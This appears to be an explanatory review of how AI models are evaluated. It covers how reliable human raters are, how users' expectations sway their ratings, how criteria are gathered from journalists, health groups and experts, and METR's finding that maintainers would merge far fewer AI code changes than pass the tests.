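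The scores vary for several reasons. Some conversations are better than others, and some raters are stricter than others. The rest is noise, which includes one rater's particular reaction to one conversation. If D, R and E are the variances that come from conversations, raters and noise, the reliability of a single rating is the share that comes from the conversations:

r = D / (D + R + E)

For accuracy r was 0.30, and for humanness it was 0.12. Averaging the scores of k raters leaves D as it is but divides the other two variances by k:

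reliability of the average = D / (D + (R + E) / k)

To write this in terms of r, set the total variance to 1, so that D equals r and R + E equals 1 − r. Multiplying the top and bottom by k then gives:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If the evaluators want a reliability of 0.8, they need k = 4 × (1 − r) / r raters for each conversation. For accuracy, where r was 0.30, this is 4 × 0.70 / 0.30, or 9.3, so they need 10 raters. For humanness, where r was 0.12, it is 4 × 0.88 / 0.12, or 29.3, so they need 30. The table applies the formula to both qualities and to novelty, for which r was 0.22.

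| Quality | 1 rater | 5 raters | 10 raters | 30 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Novelty | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Humanness | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.80 |

The calculation assumes that different people rate different conversations. If one panel rated all of them, a strict member would lower every score by about the same amount, and a smaller panel might be enough to rank the conversations.

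The humanness figure needs particular care because all the conversations in this dataset were between two people. Reliability depends on how much the conversations differ, and 200 such conversations may differ very little in how human they seem. The same raters might agree much better if half the conversations involved a clumsy chatbot.

Müller and colleagues also fitted a simpler model that doesn't separate strictness from other noise. It gave 17 of the 18 qualities a single-rater reliability of zero, which they attribute to differences in strictness. But strictness already lowers reliability in the formula above, so the two models should give similar answers when raters are spread randomly over the conversations. The zeros look more like an estimation failure. A separate measure of agreement in the study, which ranged from 0.14 to 0.28, also supports the higher figures.

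Adding more raters doesn't remove a halo effect, in which an overall impression colours the scores for individual qualities. Müller and colleagues found that scores for satisfaction, trust, intention to use the system and intention to buy rose and fell together, as did scores for accuracy, usefulness, ease of use and several others. If a rater's accuracy score mostly reflects whether they liked the conversation, averaging thirty such scores gives a very reliable measure of whether people liked the conversation, but not of accuracy. Some of these qualities may really go together, since a recommender that understands the request will probably make more accurate suggestions. To test for a halo effect, researchers could have separate groups of raters score accuracy and trust, and see whether the two still rise and fall together.

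These results measure only how much outside raters agreed with each other. The study had no ratings from the people who originally asked for a film, so it can't show whether the outsiders' ratings matched those people's own opinions. Thirty raters could agree that a recommendation was excellent even if the person who received it had already seen the film and disliked it.

### What users know and what sways them

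*AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for emotional intelligence, has the ratings that the film study lacks. Eleven people held 200 conversations with language models on topics such as friends, money and politics, without being told which model they were talking to. Afterwards they reviewed each conversation turn by turn, recording what the model had done and what they would have preferred. They also wrote an ideal reply for each turn and compared it with the model's original reply and with a second reply that took their preferences into account.

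In a small pilot, three outsiders read seven of these conversations and tried to predict the users' answers. When asked which of two replies the user had preferred, they were right 50%, 63% and 72% of the time, where guessing would be right half the time. They did better on concrete yes-or-no questions about what the user had wanted the model to do, which they got right 74% to 81% of the time. They also agreed with each other more on these questions (a kappa of 0.38 to 0.51) than on which reply was better (−0.02 to 0.23).

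The outsiders did worst at identifying what the user wanted from the conversation, such as advice or a chance to vent. Their answers overlapped with the users' by 0.07 to 0.19, where 1 is a perfect match. The outsiders may just have ticked too few options on the list.

Seven conversations are too few to show how well outsiders do in general. Also, one of the replies being compared was the user's own. Users may have preferred it partly because they had written it, which has little to do with how well a model responds.

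One of the three outsiders happened to have been the user in one of the seven conversations, and so had to predict their own answers from several weeks earlier. They matched 80% of their own yes-or-no answers, compared with 73% for other people's conversations, but only 60% of their own preferences between replies, compared with 64% for other people's. This is only one person and one conversation, but it suggests that a user's rating contains some error, so nobody should expect outsiders to match it perfectly.

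Users' ratings can also depend on what they have heard about a model. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people each used one of six GPT or Claude models to create an image, write a message about a job and invent funny acronyms. They first saw a page that was said to describe their model. The description was accurate for a third of them, but another third saw a description of a stronger model from the same family, and the rest saw one of a weaker model.

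Before the tasks, people who expected a stronger model than they got rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, and people who expected a weaker one rated it at 4.79. The gap narrowed with use but didn't close. The quality of the finished work, as scored by GPT-5, depended on which model people had used, and how the model was described had no detectable effect on it.

Morabito and colleagues then asked what made people's opinion of a model rise or fall during the session. A one-standard-deviation increase in how well the model met expectations was associated with a rise of about half a standard deviation in opinion. A gain in confidence about working with the model had a similar association. The association with the quality of the work was not distinguishable from zero on either opinion scale (−0.01 and 0.11).

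The last result is weaker than it looks, because GPT-5's quality scores correlated only about 0.30 with those of human raters, who agreed with each other no better, and noise of this size can hide a real association. Whether a model met expectations is also an opinion, so we would expect it to correlate with another opinion about the same model. The random assignment of descriptions provides firmer evidence, showing that a short description changed what people thought of a model and that working through three tasks with the model doesn't necessarily undo this effect. Participants had to spend at least five minutes on each task, but weeks of regular use might still remove the difference.

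The descriptions also affected how people worked. On the acronym task, people who expected a stronger model sent more and shorter messages. The acronyms they submitted were about twice as close to the model's wording as those of people who expected a weaker one. Expectations can therefore change the conversation as well as the user's rating of it, so they can also affect the rating of an outsider who later reads the transcript.

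Evaluators can hide the model's name, as Lubrano and colleagues did, or ask raters what they expect before they begin rating. Hiding the name makes sense when the aim is to learn which model is better. But if a company wants to know how satisfied its customers will be with a well-known product, hiding the name makes the test less realistic, because those customers will know the product's reputation.

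Hiding the name doesn't reveal problems that users can't see, such as the deadline missing from the email summary. One remedy is to ask the recipient to rate the summary twice, first as they would normally encounter it and again after reading the whole thread. A large drop in the rating means that the summary satisfied people but omitted something they needed.

### Giving raters the context they lack

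Training a rater as a psychiatrist takes years, and no rater can become the person who sent a particular message. Raters can learn about the setting more easily, because researchers can often write down the important parts. The simplest method is to give raters a role. Müller and colleagues told their raters to adopt the perspective of the person looking for a film, but had no comparison group without this instruction, so its effect is unknown. A role alone also supplies no facts, so the raters still didn't know which films the person had seen.

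Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, tested the effect of giving raters such facts. They took 3,580 queries from five evaluation datasets. Three language models all labelled 1,881 of these queries as needing more context. One example is "Is coffee good for you?", where the right answer may depend on whether the person has high blood pressure. For each query, language models wrote follow-up questions and possible answers, then picked one consistent set of answers to represent the user.

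The human raters compared pairs of responses under three conditions: neither the responding models nor the raters saw the context, only the raters saw it, or both did. Three people judged each comparison, producing 2,700 ratings.

Adding context raised agreement between human raters by about 3 to 5 percentage points, though not all of the increases were statistically significant. Agreement between LLM judges rose by about 3 to 10 points. Context also led raters to justify their choices by style and other surface features 5 to 7 points less often, and in some comparisons it reversed which model won. Agreement probably rose because a rater without context has to imagine who is asking, and two raters may imagine different people. *Towards Ecologically Valid Evaluations of Language Models* (Malaviya, 2025) treats missing context as a problem of ecological validity, since evaluations often fail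 to capture how much users' requests depend on their circumstances.

The procedure may explain part of the improvement. Raters who saw the context had to check each response against every answer in it before saying which response they preferred. This checklist could make raters more consistent and distract them from style, even if they learned little from the context. Adding a group that saw the context without the checklist would help separate the two effects.

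The contexts were also invented. When 251 people checked a sample, they found about 90% of the sets of answers realistic and about 76% of the follow-up questions important. But a realistic context can still be rare. If most people who ask about coffee have normal blood pressure, a model that wins when every imagined user has a heart condition could be worse for real users. Evaluators who want to know which model will serve their users better need each context to appear about as often in the test as it does in use.

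Whether the responding model should see the context depends on the product. A chat app that stores earlier conversations may already have information about a user's blood pressure, so a realistic test gives that information to both the model and the raters. A search box that treats every query as new doesn't have it, so only the raters should see it. This second setup favours responses that mention high blood pressure unprompted or ask about it, which a user with that condition would need.

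General facts about a user may help a rater less than facts about the request. Lubrano and colleagues asked language models to predict users' ratings, given each user's psychological profile and mood before the conversation. This information didn't improve the overall score for most of the models. However, the test covered only 25 conversations, and human raters might make better use of a profile than models do.

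Lubrano and colleagues also checked whether their three outsiders made better predictions about users who resembled them. With two outsiders, sharing the user's gender correlated strongly with better predictions on the yes-or-no questions (0.78). When they added the third, the correlation fell to 0.40, which is too weak to distinguish from chance in so small a sample. These results give little reason to think that matching raters to users by gender or age can replace telling the raters what the user wanted.

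For the email summaries, a rater would therefore learn very little from "Ana is a busy project manager". It would be more useful to say that Ana has read everything up to Tuesday, has to tell the supplier today whether to ship, and doesn't know the client has changed the order. Ideally these details come from somebody like Ana. If the researchers make them up, raters may agree closely about how well a summary meets needs that nobody in the company has.

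## How can evaluators find out what users care about?

Evaluators can avoid inventing users' needs by asking people what they need or watching them work. The findings rarely come in a form that a rater can score. For example, a reporter may want a tool to be accurate, but evaluators still have to decide which mistakes count and how to detect them.

### From a use case to a rating question

Evaluators first find out how people do the task and name the qualities those people need. They then turn each quality into something a rater or a program can observe, and check the result with the same people.

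Evaluators can start by asking users about particular occasions rather than abstract qualities. In *Towards Real-World Validity in Generative AI Benchmarks*, Li, Hagar and colleagues (2026) list the questions they used in a workshop with journalists. Groups first described what they had used AI for, or would use it for, including the inputs and outputs. They then listed what makes a result good, who gets to decide whether it is good, and what could go wrong. Finally, they designed a test, with examples of good and bad outputs and ideas about where to find the data.

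Evaluators also need to distinguish the quality they want to measure from the check they use to measure it. *LLJ Cards* (2026) is a documentation template in which people who use LLM judges record the concept they want to measure, the criteria they chose for it, and how they validated any new criteria. A check can easily fail to capture what someone means. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), nine people who build software with language models wrote checks for a model that listed the well-known names in tweets. All of them wanted to keep hashtags out of the list, but one meant that the model should ignore "#Nike" altogether, while another wanted it to list Nike without the hash sign. Both got the same automatic check, which looked for the "#" character and therefore suited only the second person.

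The final step matters because people often change their criteria once they see real outputs, which *Who Validates the Validators?* calls "criteria drift". Five of the nine participants added criteria or reinterpreted old ones as they graded. Two at first failed any list containing something other than a proper noun, but later wanted to require only that most entries were proper nouns. They may have realised their first rule was too strict, or lowered their standard to suit the model. Adding a criterion is easier to defend. In *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), a test of a tool for scoring texts, one participant had a criterion for blood loss and added the patient's age after noticing that losing blood is more serious for a child.

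Reading outputs can also narrow what people ask for. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) collected criteria from ten dietitians and maths teachers, ten people who had used such services, and five language models. All three groups wrote criteria from the prompt alone, then revised them after reading three answers. For a question about breakfast cereal, one dietitian set limits such as less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar, while one lay user wanted every ingredient listed. The language models mostly restated the prompt. After reading the answers, all three groups wrote criteria about features that the answers contained. An evaluator who asks for criteria only after people have read the answers could miss a need that no answer met, so asking both before and after is safer.

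### What the journalists wanted

Li and colleagues invited 23 practitioners who had used or developed AI tools for news. Each participant joined two 90-minute sessions in a group of three or four. Before the sessions, participants rated how important it was to benchmark models on various journalistic tasks and values, from 1 (not important) to 7 (important). The researchers used these ratings and earlier research to choose six use cases: information extraction, semantic search (searching by meaning), summarisation, turning stories into other formats, background research and fact-checking. They also chose six values: accuracy, transparency, confidence or uncertainty, accountability, objectivity and timeliness.

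The ratings helped decide what the groups discussed, but they would be a poor basis for weighting a metric. A journalist can give both accuracy and timeliness a 7 without showing which they would give up for the other. The discussions were better at revealing these conflicts. Participants said that publishing faster could mean less human checking, that disclosure could damage a news organisation's business, and that it was hard to admit uncertainty when competitors made bolder statements.

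Participants' criteria for a good output also depended on who would use it. Length and engagement were important for a summary that readers see, while bias and the attribution of sources mattered more for one that a reporter uses to research a story. Some participants would accept lower accuracy from an internal tool than from a public one. A single summarisation score would hide these details, and participants were less likely to trust scores that came without them.

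The participants also disagreed about what to build. Some wanted a standard benchmark for the industry, with shared data that news organisations would invest in together. They thought this benchmark would help them decide whether to adopt a new model and could put pressure on developers. Many others wanted a "cookbook" that would help each newsroom evaluate models for its own work.

Li and colleagues built a prototype of the cookbook for information extraction. It has three notebooks, each using the data behind a published investigation, such as one into banned goods on Amazon. Each notebook describes the scenario and the data, sets the task, defines the metrics and provides code for comparing models, which a newsroom can run or edit. They measured accuracy as agreement with the reporters' own coding of the data. For one dataset, they measured uncertainty by comparing the model's answers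 with the entries that reporters had marked "unsure". This is a reasonable check on whether a model recognises an ambiguous case, but it doesn't cover the journalists' worry about overconfident reporting.

The choice of use case depended a lot on what data was available. Data journalists sometimes publish the datasets they have coded, which made information extraction feasible. The researchers also asked participants for internal data on uses such as summarisation. Some were willing to share it for research, but no organisation would let the researchers publish it. The paper reports no trial of the notebooks with journalists, so the last of the four steps is missing. It also gives no model scores, so we can't tell whether the journalists' criteria would change how models rank.

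### Community organisations and health chatbots

Interviews take less of people's time than a day-long workshop. For *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2026) interviewed representatives of five Indian health organisations, four of which had already deployed chatbots. They used the interviews to define eight health topics and a catch-all category. Fifteen paid workers then wrote 810 questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Twenty-three native speakers, 12 of whom had also written questions, rated the answers of three models.

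The interviews clearly shaped the questions, which include many that a medical exam would not. For example, one woman whose earlier child was born by Caesarean asks what to do if she wants a normal delivery this time. The organisations' influence on the rating criteria is harder to see. Their representatives had said that a chatbot should first ask for missing details, reassure people without being prescriptive, and take account of the user's family and social circumstances. The final criteria were clarity and fluency, helpfulness and relevance, perceived accuracy, and completeness and conciseness, which evaluators could have chosen without interviewing anyone. Hamna and colleagues explain that they were evaluating single answers and needed criteria that non-experts could apply. But a single answer can still ask for a missing detail, and a rater could easily check whether it does.

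When comparing pairs of answers, the raters preferred Qwen3 overall, while GPT-4o as a judge preferred Sarvam-M. Both put Llama 3.1 last. The raters chose by personal preference, not by the four criteria. On those criteria, human and LLM judges ranked the models in broadly the same order. The study didn't compare these rankings with those of a standard medical benchmark.

### Experts inside a development team

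Experts who are consulted may still have little influence. In Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026), *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, one researcher spent 12 weeks on a university team building a chatbot to advise instructors on teaching. The three developers drafted evaluation criteria from online guides to good practice, but found them too generic. They then held three 90-minute workshops, each with two paid teaching experts, who edited the draft, compared their opinions with an LLM judge's scores, and tried the chatbot.

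The experts made the criteria more descriptive but suggested only minor edits. Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues think this was because the experts couldn't see how an edit would change the judge's scores. Starting from a finished draft may also have encouraged them to correct the wording instead of asking what was missing. Some found it hard to remember that they were assessing the criteria and not the chatbot. One wanted to see the criteria before the session, and another wanted to edit them and watch the scores change.

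The team later asked experts to rate the chatbot's answers, but this was so tedious that the developers took over the rating. They also questioned the importance of any criterion on which most scores were perfect, because it didn't distinguish the models. But users may still need what such a criterion measures, and a later version of the chatbot could fail it. The developers used the criteria to compare their chatbot with a standard GPT model. The study doesn't report whether the experts' edits changed the result of this comparison.

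### How people try out models for themselves

Many users already have their own tests. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) studied "vibe-testing", in which people try a model on their own tasks and judge the answers by their own standards. They surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all of them technical, and analysed 40 public comparisons of models from sources such as blogs, forums and YouTube. Of the volunteers, 86% had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. When asked how they judged outputs, 92% chose correctness, 59% clarity and 41% fit with their workflow.

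The researchers used this material to derive seven ways users vary the input, such as how much context they give, and eleven aspects of how they judge outputs. They then automated the process for programming problems. To do this, they wrote descriptions of four imagined users, each with preferences and weights for different qualities. A language model rewrote benchmark prompts to suit each user, and LLM judges compared the answers from that user's point of view. If only one model solved the problem, that model won automatically.

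The table shows how often GPT-5.1 beat GPT-4o on 100 problems. The neutral rewording of the prompt added nothing about the user.

| Imagined user | Original prompt | Neutral rewording | Personalised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 9% | 8% | 94% |
| Intermediate learner | 16% | 19% | 77% |
| AI researcher | 63% | 70% | 97% |
| Advanced developer | 88% | 95% | 82% |

The original prompts were the same for all four users, so the first column shows the effect of changing whose preferences count. The beginner's preferences favour GPT-4o and the advanced developer's favour GPT-5.1. Personalising the prompts reverses the result for the beginner. Itzhak and colleagues noticed that GPT-5.1 often gives concise answers by default. It may have lost on the original prompts because they didn't include a request for the explanations a beginner wants. If real beginners do ask for explanations, the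 original benchmark would point to the wrong model. The effect was much weaker for two Qwen models of different sizes.

These are still imagined users, and the researchers chose their preferences. Six graduate students checked a small sample, limited to shorter comparisons on which at least two LLM judges had agreed. The students agreed with the LLM judges 89% of the time on the original prompts, but on the personalised prompts agreement was low and the results were inconclusive. Itzhak and colleagues acknowledge that the shifts may partly reflect the judges' own preferences, and present the system as a proof of concept.

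So users' priorities can in principle reverse a ranking, but none of these four projects shows that criteria gathered from real users did so. A direct test would have the same raters score the same outputs twice, once with generic criteria and once with the users' criteria, and compare the resulting model rankings.

### What people say and what helps them

Even a careful interview only reveals needs that people can put into words. Users can't report problems they don't notice, and they may ask for things that don't help them. One of the health organisations told Hamna and colleagues that its own chatbot had not been widely adopted because health workers preferred to ask colleagues or search the web. Better criteria for judging the chatbot's answers would not have revealed this.

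Watching people work can reveal such habits, but it isn't always possible. The teaching chatbot's developers wanted to record real consultations between instructors and teaching experts, but gave up the idea because recording could have discouraged instructors from taking part and damaged the trust that the consultations depend on. Instead, they staged a few conversations, then had 18 experts type replies to a simulated instructor. This protected the instructors' privacy, but the experts were no longer responding to real problems.

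### When the people concerned disagree

The health organisations reported that community health workers tended to prefer concise answers, while patients and caregivers favoured longer, more reassuring ones. One organisation valued reassurance even if it was slightly optimistic, and another wanted complete facts with references. Hamna and colleagues respond that their criteria are meant to give a broad view of an answer rather than rigidly define a good one. But anyone choosing a model must still decide how much each quality counts.

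Suppose model A scores 0.9 for brevity and 0.5 for reassurance, and model B scores 0.6 and 0.7. If brevity has weight w and reassurance has weight 1 − w, then A's lead is:

0.3 × w − 0.2 × (1 − w) = 0.5 × w − 0.2

A wins if w is above 0.4, and B wins if it is below. Equal weights favor the model the health workers prefer, so they are not neutral here. If the evaluators publish the separate scores and the break-even weight, a clinic can see whether its own priorities put w above or below 0.4.

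### Who gets invited

Small groups can miss needs that are fairly common. If one user in ten has a need, the chance that none of five randomly chosen people has it is 0.9 to the power of 5, or 59%. With 23 people it falls to 9%. Even 23 people are too few to estimate a need's frequency precisely, so a workshop is better for finding needs than for measuring how common they are.

The people in these studies were not a random sample. Of the 23 journalism practitioners, three had "reporter" in their job title, five worked at academic institutions and one worked in local media. The 15 people who wrote the health questions were aged 19 to 36, and all used chatbots regularly. Their questions about old age therefore came from a younger person's point of view, and inviting more people of the same kind would not fix this.

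Li and colleagues acknowledge that small local newsrooms may lack the staff to take part, although AI could help them considerably. They suggest explicitly including such groups or designing evaluations for them. They also suggest involving people outside the profession, such as news audiences. Hamna and colleagues say the organisations stressed that their views could not replace input from users, which is one reason the project involved both. They plan to have organisations review the questions and criteria in future rounds.

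### Comparing results from custom criteria

If two newsrooms define accuracy differently, their scores aren't comparable, even if they test the same model. Li and colleagues hope that newsrooms will use a common structure for their notebooks so that somebody can eventually combine them into a larger benchmark for journalism. The kind of documentation that *LLJ Cards* proposes would show where definitions differ, but to make their scores comparable, newsrooms would need to use some of the same test items and criteria alongside their own.

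Tailored criteria don't prevent comparisons between models, as long as every model is judged by the same ones. For HealthBench, a medical benchmark, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, or nearly ten per conversation. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of such methods, calls the cost of relying on experts prohibitive and gives it as the reason for automating the work. The generic criteria that language models wrote about cereal and algebra are a reason not to automate all of it, though those models date from 2023 and 2024 and had only minimal instructions. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues recommend combining experts, lay users and language models in stages to balance quality against cost.

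## Do automatic scores match the judgement that counts in practice?

Evaluators often leave scoring to a program, but in many kinds of work a particular person, such as an editor, a client or the maintainer of a software project, decides whether the result is good enough to use. Researchers can check an automatic metric by having that person judge the same outputs and comparing their judgements with the metric's scores. Some of the clearest checks of this kind concern code.

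### Passing the tests and getting merged

SWE-bench Verified has 500 test items from 12 open-source Python projects, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page. Each item starts from an issue (a bug report or feature request) that someone has since resolved. The model gets the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and writes its own change. The benchmark then runs tests written by the person who made the original fix, and the model has solved the item if its change passes.

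These tests check how the code behaves, which is only part of what a project needs. Suppose an issue reports that a function crashes when it receives an empty list. A model could copy thirty lines from another file, add a special case for empty lists, and pass every test. The project's maintainers, who decide which changes to merge into the main code, might still reject the change because they would have to maintain two copies of the same thirty lines. They also want a change to include documentation and its own tests, follow the project's style, and leave everything else working.

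### Four maintainers review the same changes

In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a study that compared the two standards. Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes covering 95 of the benchmark's issues. Two maintain the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one maintains the documentation generator Sphinx, and one maintains the testing tool pytest. The changes came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

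The maintainers said whether they would merge each change or ask for revisions, and gave their main reason. They also reviewed 47 of the original human changes, which their projects had already merged. METR told them that people had written some of the changes, but not which ones.

Hiding who wrote the code matters because reviewers treat AI-written code differently. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers how willing they would be to accept a change without further explanation if it had passed its automated checks. For changes that reorganise code without altering what it does, 146 respondents rated the AI-written version lower than the human-written one, and 21 rated it higher. For added tests, the figures were 81 and 39.

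Outside a study, maintainers often know or suspect who wrote a change. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) studied proposed changes that maintainers had marked as low-quality AI work. Some maintainers rejected AI contributions on principle, and others gave no reason except that a change looked AI-generated. Most of the changes received no comment. Openly AI-written changes might therefore do worse in practice than in METR's study.

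The tests and the maintainers' reviews covered the same changes for the same issues, so the choice of test items can't explain why their results differed. The study made the method of judging more realistic but didn't change the test items.

The main analysis counts any change that failed the tests as one the maintainers would have rejected. To check this assumption, METR had maintainers review 31 such changes, covering 27 issues. Only one issue had a valid change that the tests had wrongly failed. The 31 changes weren't a random sample, but correcting for errors at this rate made little difference to the results.

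### Adjusting for strict reviewers

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, even though their projects had merged every one of them. They were usually close to accepting the rest, and rated the human changes as about 90% of the way to being mergeable on average. Some rejections of AI-written changes probably also reflect strict or inconsistent reviewing, so METR divides the models' acceptance rates by the human one:

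adjusted acceptance = share of AI changes accepted / 0.68

A model with 34% of its changes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. The test scores need no adjustment because all the human changes pass the tests.

On average, the models' test scores were 24.2 percentage points higher than their adjusted acceptance rates, and 34.9 points higher than their unadjusted ones. These two gaps are enough to work out the averages behind them. If T is the average test score and M is the average unadjusted acceptance rate, both in percentage points, then:

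T − M = 34.9

T − M / 0.68 = 24.2

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives M / 0.68 − M = 10.7, so M is about 22.7 and T is about 57.6. The models therefore passed the tests on about 58% of issues, but maintainers would have merged their changes on only about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. Maintainers accepted about 39% of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human-written ones.

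The adjustment would be right if maintainers wrongly rejected good AI-written changes as often as good human ones, and never accepted bad changes. If they sometimes accepted bad ones, the adjustment makes the models look too good. The 68% is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 changes. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The gap would be about 15 points at 54% and 29 points at 80%, compared with 24.2 at 68%, so its size is uncertain, but there is a gap across the whole interval.

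### Why maintainers rejected working code

Maintainers could reject a change because it didn't properly resolve the issue, because it broke other code, or because the code was poor, for example if it was verbose or ignored the project's standards. Some changes that had passed the tests were rejected for not properly resolving the issue, so the tests had missed faults in the behaviour they were supposed to check. More thorough tests could catch these faults, but they would do little to detect verbose code.

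The reasons for rejection also reveal progress that a single score does not show. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted its changes at nearly the same rate. Many changes that would previously have failed the tests now failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was considerably weaker than the Claude models.

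Maintainers' objections to small details don't explain most of the gap between their judgements and the models' test scores. METR repeated the analysis with a lower bar, counting a change as successful if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human changes met this standard, but the models' scores were still only about half their test scores.

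### Does the gap affect rankings and trends?

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's estimates suggest that time horizons fall much more for some models than for others when humans review the work, so test scores may rank the models wrongly.

| Model | Time horizon judged by tests | Time horizon judged by maintainers |
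|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second on test results but ties for last on maintainers' judgements. This fits its weakness in code quality, but the individual figures are unreliable. Most tasks in the benchmark take people similar amounts of time, so estimating time horizons requires extrapolation. METR is confident only that test scores greatly overstate time horizons.

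The evidence on trends is weaker too. Adjusted acceptance rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but a 95% interval for this difference runs from about −1 to 20. When METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points and was far from statistically significant. In scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than test scores. The gap between the levels of the two measures was more consistent, appearing in all three projects at 18 points in scikit-learn, 23 in Sphinx and 43 in pytest. The study therefore does not show that models were getting better at passing tests without getting better at writing code that maintainers want.

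### What limits the finding

The models had one attempt at each issue. A human contributor can usually read the maintainer's comments and try again, so the study doesn't compare people and models on equal terms. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems, and doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code.

The review was also less realistic than it could have been. Projects normally run automated checks on every proposed change, but these weren't available for the old versions of the code, so the maintainers relied on their own reading and on being told that the changes had passed a set of tests. They also had to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models, since the models hadn't been asked to write any. Some maintainers may have recognised the human changes, which were already part of their projects.

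The three projects contain 19% of the benchmark's items. They don't include Django, a framework for building websites, which accounts for 231 of the 500 items by Willison's count. The models' test scores on the three projects' 95 issues were close to their scores on the whole benchmark, but test scores don't measure how strict Django's maintainers would be. The gap varied so much between the three projects that the average for all twelve could be quite different.

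METR's *Research Update*, from August 2025, had reported similar results from a much smaller sample. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers reviewed its changes for 15 of the tasks, including four that had passed the tests, and judged that none was ready to merge. All four that had passed lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had missing or substandard documentation. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each of the four, whereas people had taken 1.3 hours on average to do the tasks from scratch.

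That earlier review was stricter in one way, since it counted missing tests against the model, and its reviewers weren't maintainers of the projects. Four changes are also too few to estimate a rate precisely. If maintainers accept 39% of test-passing changes, as in the later study, the chance that they reject all of a random four is 0.61 to the power of 4, or about 14%. The two results are compatible, but the later one is much better evidence.

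### Writing the maintainer's judgement into the score

Few evaluators could pay maintainers to review every new model's work. FrontierCode is a benchmark meant to record maintainers' judgement once, as written grading criteria, and then apply it automatically. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. One task asked for a helper function that would print every warning in a program. For a warning several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the helper for the first line and printed the others directly. Users would see the same text, but if somebody later changed where the helper sends warnings, the remaining lines would still go to the old place. Under the criteria, this is a reason to reject the model's code change.

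The people who wrote each task also tested its scoring by submitting lazy or wrong solutions to see whether any would pass, and valid but unusual ones to see whether any would fail. Lu and colleagues report far fewer grading errors than in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder coding benchmark with some faulty items. However, they work for Cognition, which sells a coding agent. They say maintainers would approve any change that satisfies the criteria, but their announcement doesn't report testing this by comparing maintainers' decisions on finished changes with the automatic ones.

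Benchmarks like Senior SWE-Bench can't be used to measure whether METR's gap has narrowed, because they changed both the tasks and the scoring. Snorkel AI (2026), which created Senior SWE-Bench, reported in July that Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had each produced a "tasteful" solution to 34.7% of its tasks. That figure alone doesn't separate code that failed to work from working code that a senior engineer would dislike. The models also succeeded on different tasks. Each solved 33, but only 13 were common to all three. To learn whether the gap has changed, researchers would need to have maintainers review the newer models' test-passing code, ideally with a chance for the models to revise it.

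### Metrics for conversation

Conversational replies can't be tested by running them, as code can, so automatic metrics usually compare a reply with a stored one or have an LLM judge score it. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) checks 12 such metrics against human ratings. The researchers work at Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and hired professional script writers there to write conversations between a user and an assistant. The resulting dataset, UPHELD, has about 800 conversations on matters such as cancelling a subscription or choosing what to study.

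At each turn, language models wrote the next line without seeing the writer's version. Five hired annotators compared the model's line with the writer's, without knowing who had written which. They rated how similar the two were in content and in style, and whether the model's line was a reasonable continuation. The table shows the correlation between some of the metrics and these ratings, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

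| Metric | Content | Style | Reasonableness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words (ROUGE-1) | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Similarity of meaning (embeddings) | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| Best of four LLM judges | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| Combination of metrics (random forest) | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.52 |

The combination does best here, but it was trained on ratings from the same dataset. On two other sets of conversations, its correlation for content fell to 0.23 and 0.32, below several single metrics. Another way of combining the metrics did better on those two sets, at 0.49 and 0.54.

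Some of the mismatch comes from the human ratings, since the annotators agreed only modestly with each other (a kappa of 0.33). An LLM judge giving yes-or-no verdicts matched the annotators' verdict 93% of the time when all five agreed, and about 76% of the time when the most popular rating had only two votes. The reasonableness column is also hard to interpret, because annotators found well over 80% of every model's lines reasonable, and a metric can't correlate strongly with a rating that hardly varies.

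Poor prompts may also have put the LLM judges at a disadvantage. The researchers asked one judge whether a line seemed natural and human, but compared its answers with ratings of content. However, when Subasic and colleagues gave a judge the annotators' own instructions, its correlation for content was still only 0.36, so poor prompts are unlikely to explain all of the mismatch.

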